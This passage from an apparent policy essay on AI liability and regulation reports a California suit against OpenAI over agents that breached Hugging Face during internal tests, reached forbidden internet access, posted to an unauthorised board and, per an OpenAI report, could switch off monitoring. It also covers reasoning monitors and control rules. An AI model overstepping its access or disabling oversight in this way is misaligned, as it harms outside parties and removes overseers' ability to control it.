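- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents only in general terms.

The figure of 80 is a better measure of disclosure than of danger, because it presumably includes minor cases and OpenAI's competitors haven't published comparable counts. The gap between 80 and 27 shows how much information a subpoena can obtain that voluntary disclosure and the reporting statutes had not, even from a company that allegedly resisted the subpoena.

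OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since July and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In a fuller statement, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations its agents had affected (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

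The two sides also differ on who discovered the attack. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In its August report, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

California is asking a court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants give up any profits from them, and charge each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If every misleading statement to a customer counted, the total could be thousands of times larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each deceptive marketing message about pelvic implants as a violation.

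Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that some agents inside the company could switch off monitoring, and a later research paper on why more capable models are harder to supervise. As in the FTC's case against Illuminate, this gives companies a reason not to look for problems. But his deception claim makes it risky for a company to reassure the public while withholding bad news. It isn't yet clear which effect is stronger.

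### Evidence of investment after Hugging Face

The best evidence that a developer invested more in safety is OpenAI's own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026). After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company also moved staff to security and safety work and used significantly more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning.

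OpenAI made that monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use software tools. Staff must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also built more isolated test environments and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

All of this counts as safety investment under the definition used for other industries, and the delay may be the most expensive part. OpenAI refers to "significant cost and delays" but gives no dollar figure, number of staff or amount of computing power. It was facing questions from attorneys general, so it had a strong incentive to describe its effort favorably. Still, a company would struggle to hide from its employees that a supposedly paused training run was continuing.

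The report also shows that OpenAI had invested little beforehand in some precautions that needed few extra resources. It had already built a system for monitoring models' reasoning but wasn't running it on the tests in question. OpenAI later found that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In another experiment, the instructions and software that surround models in ChatGPT cut their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Using these safeguards would mainly have required more computing power, and might have made the test less informative, since OpenAI had removed some protections to see what the models could do.

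OpenAI attributes the new spending to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and doesn't credit any law. The penalties under SB 53 are too small to explain the pause by themselves. If holding back a model for a month costs a developer $500 million in sales, that is 500 times the maximum penalty. Fear of lawsuits, EU fines or stricter laws could explain more, but by late August no government had sued over the attack.

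In September, OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer intends, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI appears to have been enforcing its own policy, but it made the decision while California was investigating it, when releasing an unreliable model would have been unusually risky.

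### Law, publicity, customers and company policy

The new statutes have most clearly affected what developers write down. In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had sections on detecting, investigating and reporting "critical safety incidents", SB 53's term, and on "systemic risk", the EU's term. Law is the obvious explanation for the change because the framework uses the same vocabulary.

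But a written procedure didn't guarantee action. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to an unauthorised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this activity was. OpenAI later conceded that it should have responded faster to early signs, and it has since written clearer rules about who must act and who can stop a test.

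Publicity explains OpenAI's next disclosure policy better than law does. On September 5, the day after outside researchers described the wiki incident, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers didn't intend. It published the framework eleven days later, along with further cases. No statute had changed between the two dates, although EU officials were also pressing developers to take reporting seriously.

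| Change | Likeliest explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, September 2025 | A lawsuit and the publicity around it | Work may have begun earlier |
| Written incident procedures, by May 2026 | SB 53 and the EU AI Act | OpenAI might have written some without them |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of two models, June 2026 | Export controls | Little, since the government forced it |
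| Training pause and wider monitoring, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident and company policy | Managers may also have expected lawsuits |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Lawsuits, publicity and demand from parents | These are impossible to separate |
| New disclosure framework, September 2026 | Outside researchers' findings | Regulators were also asking questions |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Company policy | California was investigating |

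The evidence for these attributions is mainly timing and what the companies said, so it is much weaker than the evidence from Texas or Gujarat. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done after the attack if SB 53 had not passed. The laws and lawsuits also overlap so much that a developer may be responding to the general prospect of government action rather than to any one measure.

OpenAI's customers used models with safety filters and monitoring, but many of those protections were absent from the internal tests that led to the attack. The risk of losing customers probably explains some of the difference, since a customer who has a bad experience with ChatGPT can switch to a competitor. Hugging Face had no such option because it hadn't chosen to take part in OpenAI's test.

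## Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers

Legal scholars disagree about how careful liability alone can make frontier AI developers. Their arguments depend on assumptions about firms, courts and regulators, and many of these assumptions can be tested against the record of older industries.

### What developers choose to find out

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A test result can help a victim prove that a model caused an injury. It can also show that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead a court to add punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters more in AI than elsewhere because society relies on a few companies to discover the risks of their own technology.

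Lawyers' resistance to written breach reports is some evidence that fear of lawsuits makes firms learn less, although it doesn't show how much less. But that fear doesn't stop all disclosure, since OpenAI has published research that California now uses against it. Ramakrishnan adds that regulators can demand tests or reports from makers of cars and chemicals, but not from AI developers. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have narrowed that difference, though SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests.

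Strict liability could push a developer toward a more dangerous release if harm from that release is harder to trace. Suppose a developer can offer a model through its own servers, which record how people use it, or let anyone download it. The hosted model has a 2 percent chance of enabling a $1 billion cyberattack, and victims could trace the attack to the model 80 percent of the time. The downloadable model has a 4 percent chance, but victims could trace the attack only 20 percent of the time. The developer's expected liability is $16 million for the hosted model and $8 million for the downloadable one, so it saves money by choosing the more dangerous release. Under a negligence rule, a court could at least count that choice against the developer.

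Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that legislatures could add. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators.

The extra damages might not need to be large. The battery company skipped its test because a report would have raised the victims' chance of winning from 60 to 90 percent. If untested firms had to pay just over 10 percent more in damages, the company would run the test.

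Another proposed penalty would apply to a developer that caused a catastrophe without using a precaution that a comparable developer already used. This would help spread good practice, but it could also backfire, because it would give developers a reason to hope that no competitor adopts an expensive safeguard. Osorio accused the saw makers of agreeing not to adopt one for much the same reason, and a handful of AI companies could reach such an agreement more easily.

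All of these penalties require a victim to win a lawsuit, so they don't help when nobody can trace the harm. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that they would be enough.

### Harm larger than the developer

Ramakrishnan's other main argument is the judgment-proof problem on a much larger scale. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the expected costs, assuming a developer owes nothing if it meets the court's standard.

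| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if courts require the advanced programme | Developer's cost if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m | $200m |

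Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives it a reason to take more care, because doing so improves its chance of escaping liability. The figures support this if courts require the advanced programme, which the developer then adopts. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer chooses the basic one, because meeting the standard costs more than risking bankruptcy. It would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $30 billion in assets.

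The leading developers are worth more than $30 billion, but a catastrophe would destroy much of that value before victims could claim it. Ramakrishnan also considers harms of $1 trillion or more. The evidence from Texas oil wells and *Bestfoods* supports his premise that firms take less care when they can't pay for the damage.

He also warns that a developer in financial trouble might gamble on rushing out a model. Suppose a developer with $50 billion expects to lose an $80 billion lawsuit. If it carries on as normal, its shareholders will get nothing. If it rushes out a model with a 30 percent chance of earning $60 billion, they have a 30 percent chance of keeping $30 billion and nothing more to lose if the model does further harm. No frontier developer is known to have been in this position. OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack, but the attack didn't threaten to bankrupt it.

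Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and that independent parties need legal power to check this before any harm occurs. In a September 2024 opinion article headed "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he argued that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged, but he now says they are emerging.

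The change is mostly about timing. Four months before that article, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

### Whether regulators know enough

Liability has weaknesses, but a regulator may not do better. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that regulators know too little about AI to set good standards, and that experts disagree too much about the risks for lawmakers to agree on how strict a rule should be. A developer that must pay for harm can use what it knows about its own models to choose precautions without waiting for that agreement, and it has a reason to do more than any rule requires.

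But under liability, a developer's investment in safety depends on its own estimate of the risks, which may be as wrong as the depot owner's estimate of the chance of a fire. The developer that most underestimates the risks may be the quickest to release a dangerous model.

Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts to ask narrow questions under negligence. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a heavy car. Weil thinks courts would similarly ask whether a developer used the usual safety methods, not whether it should have built the model at all.

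Ramakrishnan replies that courts do sometimes ask the broader question. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Following industry custom isn't always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against a tugboat without a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly lacked one. Courts have little experience applying these ideas to frontier models, so either prediction could be right.

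Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer on obvious misbehaviour. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases such as an AI agent that is told to start an internet business and steals people's identities to make money. The original developer would have to pay if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could have foreseen this. Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone. Under both proposals, victims could win without identifying the precaution the developer should have taken.

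### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that compensation can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), he proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial, where some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a similar system might deceive people on a far larger scale.

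The proposal works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage. If 1,000 related accidents occur for every catastrophe, courts need to add $1 billion to the award in each case. If only 10 occur, they need to add $100 billion, which the developer may not have. California's allegations against OpenAI suggest that small incidents may be common, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

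American courts probably wouldn't award such sums under current law. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer might owe them if it released a model despite clear warnings, but usually not if it took every known precaution.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the victims of the drug trial received $5 million in compensation, a court could add perhaps $45 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $1 billion that Weil's approach would require.

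Courts have sometimes increased punitive damages because of harm that could have happened. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award in a case with only $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, which would include most of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe.

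A legislature could instead create a penalty payable to the government. Someone would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and Weil's case for liability began with the claim that regulators can't judge such risks well. He acknowledges that courts would need better methods for estimating them. He also says that requiring approval before release, as with new drugs, may be needed as a backstop if small accidents turn out to be rare.

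### Insurers as private regulators

If developers faced more liability, they would probably buy more insurance, and insurers could charge careless developers more. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that this would make AI much safer, because cyber insurance did little to improve security.

Cyber insurers had poor data because companies didn't have to report most attacks. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and usually based premiums on a company's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore saved little on insurance. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked, partly because lawyers were cautious about breach reports. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

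Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems in AI, where a victim may never learn that an attacker used a model. They would start with mandatory reporting, which would give insurers and regulators better data.

Trout (2026) is more hopeful in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for a company that insures AI risks, although he says he finished the research before joining and the company didn't fund it. He points out that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and require basic controls such as multifactor authentication.

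Insurance can make firms less careful, since somebody else pays for the damage. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can still reduce harm overall if firms had poor incentives to begin with and the insurer monitors them well. He thinks AI developers do have poor incentives, because they are racing for customers, could cause more harm than they can pay for, and share the benefits of safety research with competitors.

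His main precedent is nuclear power. Early insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. But nuclear operators also had a powerful safety regulator and had to carry insurance, so the example doesn't show what insurers would achieve without either.

The current AI market is far from meeting Trout's conditions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance cover. An insurer with a $300 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has little reason to make the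 worst accidents less severe.

Trout proposes that the major developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover catastrophes. If they won't, the government could require them to buy such cover and stop them from using their own insurance subsidiaries. Trout expects a mutual to monitor its members closely because they would all pay for one member's accident, though it couldn't spread a trillion-dollar loss across a handful of companies. It would have to be willing to impose expensive requirements on its owners, and depending on them for money could make it lenient, as it did the auditors in Gujarat who underreported pollution from the plants that paid them.

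### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability in return for more oversight. Ball objects mainly to lawsuits over what customers do with a model. He argues that people can misuse intelligence in almost any way, so a court could call nearly every misuse foreseeable. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball thinks AI will become similarly basic to the economy.

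Ball also thinks that victims will sue the richest company instead of the most blameworthy one. When a Chinese start-up released an AI agent called Manus, which used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic was the easiest target for an American lawsuit. Ball reports that only about half the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

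Under his proposal, the government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards couldn't be sued over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover a model that escaped on its own, so OpenAI could still be sued over an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

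Much depends on how good the standards are, because a lax rule that protects firms from lawsuits can make them less careful. If certifiers sometimes approve unsafe developers, Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model supports full protection from lawsuits only for activities worth having even from an unsafe firm. Ball's comparison of AI with phone lines suggests he thinks AI is such an activity, but that is harder to believe of an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

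Developers would also choose their own certifier. Under Ball's proposal, the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients and so give each developer a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But if one certifier covered most of the industry, the government might hesitate to revoke its licence, just as the FDA hesitates to stop production of a scarce drug. Assigning auditors at random helped to solve a similar problem in Gujarat, but assigning certifiers at random would end the competition between them that Ball wants.

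### Broad principles before precise rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, agree with Weil that developers know more than regulators, but think a regulator can judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate long before it could write its own detailed list of precautions. They would begin with broad duties, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level, and make them more precise as safety methods improve.

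In the meantime, regulators would supervise developers closely. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and some officials might work permanently in its offices. Regulators would also need investigative powers and much more expertise.

The supervision is essential to this plan because, without it, broad duties could be as hard to enforce as the FTC's older orders. SB 53 carries a similar risk, since nobody in the state government routinely checks whether developers keep their promises.

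Judging a developer's precautions may also be harder than Schuett and colleagues assume. OpenAI had no definitive test of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, and a regulator would have had the same difficulty. Even in drug manufacturing, where the science is much better understood, FDA investigators vary considerably in how strict they are.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty because they are large and rich. Developers can afford lawyers, but an unpredictable standard can still weaken their incentive to take care. Close supervision would reduce that uncertainty, as inspections do for drug makers.

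Schuett and colleagues concede that a rule-heavy approach would be better if adequate safety measures already existed, and for some risks they may now exist. OpenAI's compulsory monitoring and its 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts are natural candidates for early rules because an inspector could check them.

### AI compared with crypto, data security and drugs

Five features help to show how far the records of the SEC, FTC and FDA apply to AI.

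| | Crypto firms | Companies holding personal data | Drug makers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm compared with assets | Often larger, as at FTX | Usually affordable for large companies | Affordable for many large firms, but not for NECC | Affordable in most cases; far larger in a catastrophe |
| Who understands the risk | Firms and regulators both understand custody | Outside experts know the common flaws | The FDA and manufacturers both know a great deal | Developers know most, but still not enough |
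| Speed of change | Fast for products, slow for custody | Fast for attacks, slow for basic precautions | Slow | Very fast |
| Number of firms | Many | Almost every large company | Thousands | A handful |
| Whether victims can trace harm | Usually, once a firm fails | Often to a breach, but less easily to one person's loss | Usually for contamination; side effects may need large studies | Often for chatbots; hard for misuse, especially of downloaded models |

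By Shavell's criteria, the possible size of an AI catastrophe and the difficulty of tracing misuse favour rules set in advance. Developers' superior knowledge favours liability, and the speed of change makes precise rules risky. Because there are few firms, regulators can afford to supervise them closely, but a detailed rule applies to few firms before it goes out of date. Large developers may also take fewer precautions to influence a future standard, as Kotowski and colleagues predict.

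In the SEC's crypto cases, the order on Binance's customer assets did more for safety than charges of failing to register. This suggests that AI regulators should penalize poor containment or monitoring as well as missing paperwork.

The crypto firms' complaint about fair notice applies less to AI lawsuits, because a developer accused of negligence can defend itself by showing that it took care. Japan's custody rule is also hard to copy for AI, because inspectors can't yet measure a model's safety the way they can count a customer's bitcoin.

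**The FTC and data security.** The FTC's experience with company-chosen assessors is a reason to be cautious about the White House accord, and its defeat in *LabMD* is a reason to write specific duties into any order against an AI developer.

The FTC's practice of acting after a data breach is a poor model for the worst AI risks. Most breaches do limited damage, and because the same flaws recur for decades, thousands of other companies can learn from one case what to fix. With AI, the next serious failure may be quite different from the last, and it could be too large for anyone to compensate the victims.

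**The FDA and drugs.** Regular inspection carries over well, because inspecting five AI developers every month would take only 60 visits a year. Finding inspectors who understand frontier models would be much harder than paying for the visits. The FDA's power to delay pending approvals could also carry over, since delaying a new model would cost a developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

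Drug trials are a less useful precedent. They measure a fixed product's effects on the kind of patients who will take it, while AI developers keep updating their models and customers keep finding new uses. Trials also miss rare harms. Approval before sale comes too late to prevent damage during internal testing, so an AI regulator would need to oversee some tests as well as releases.
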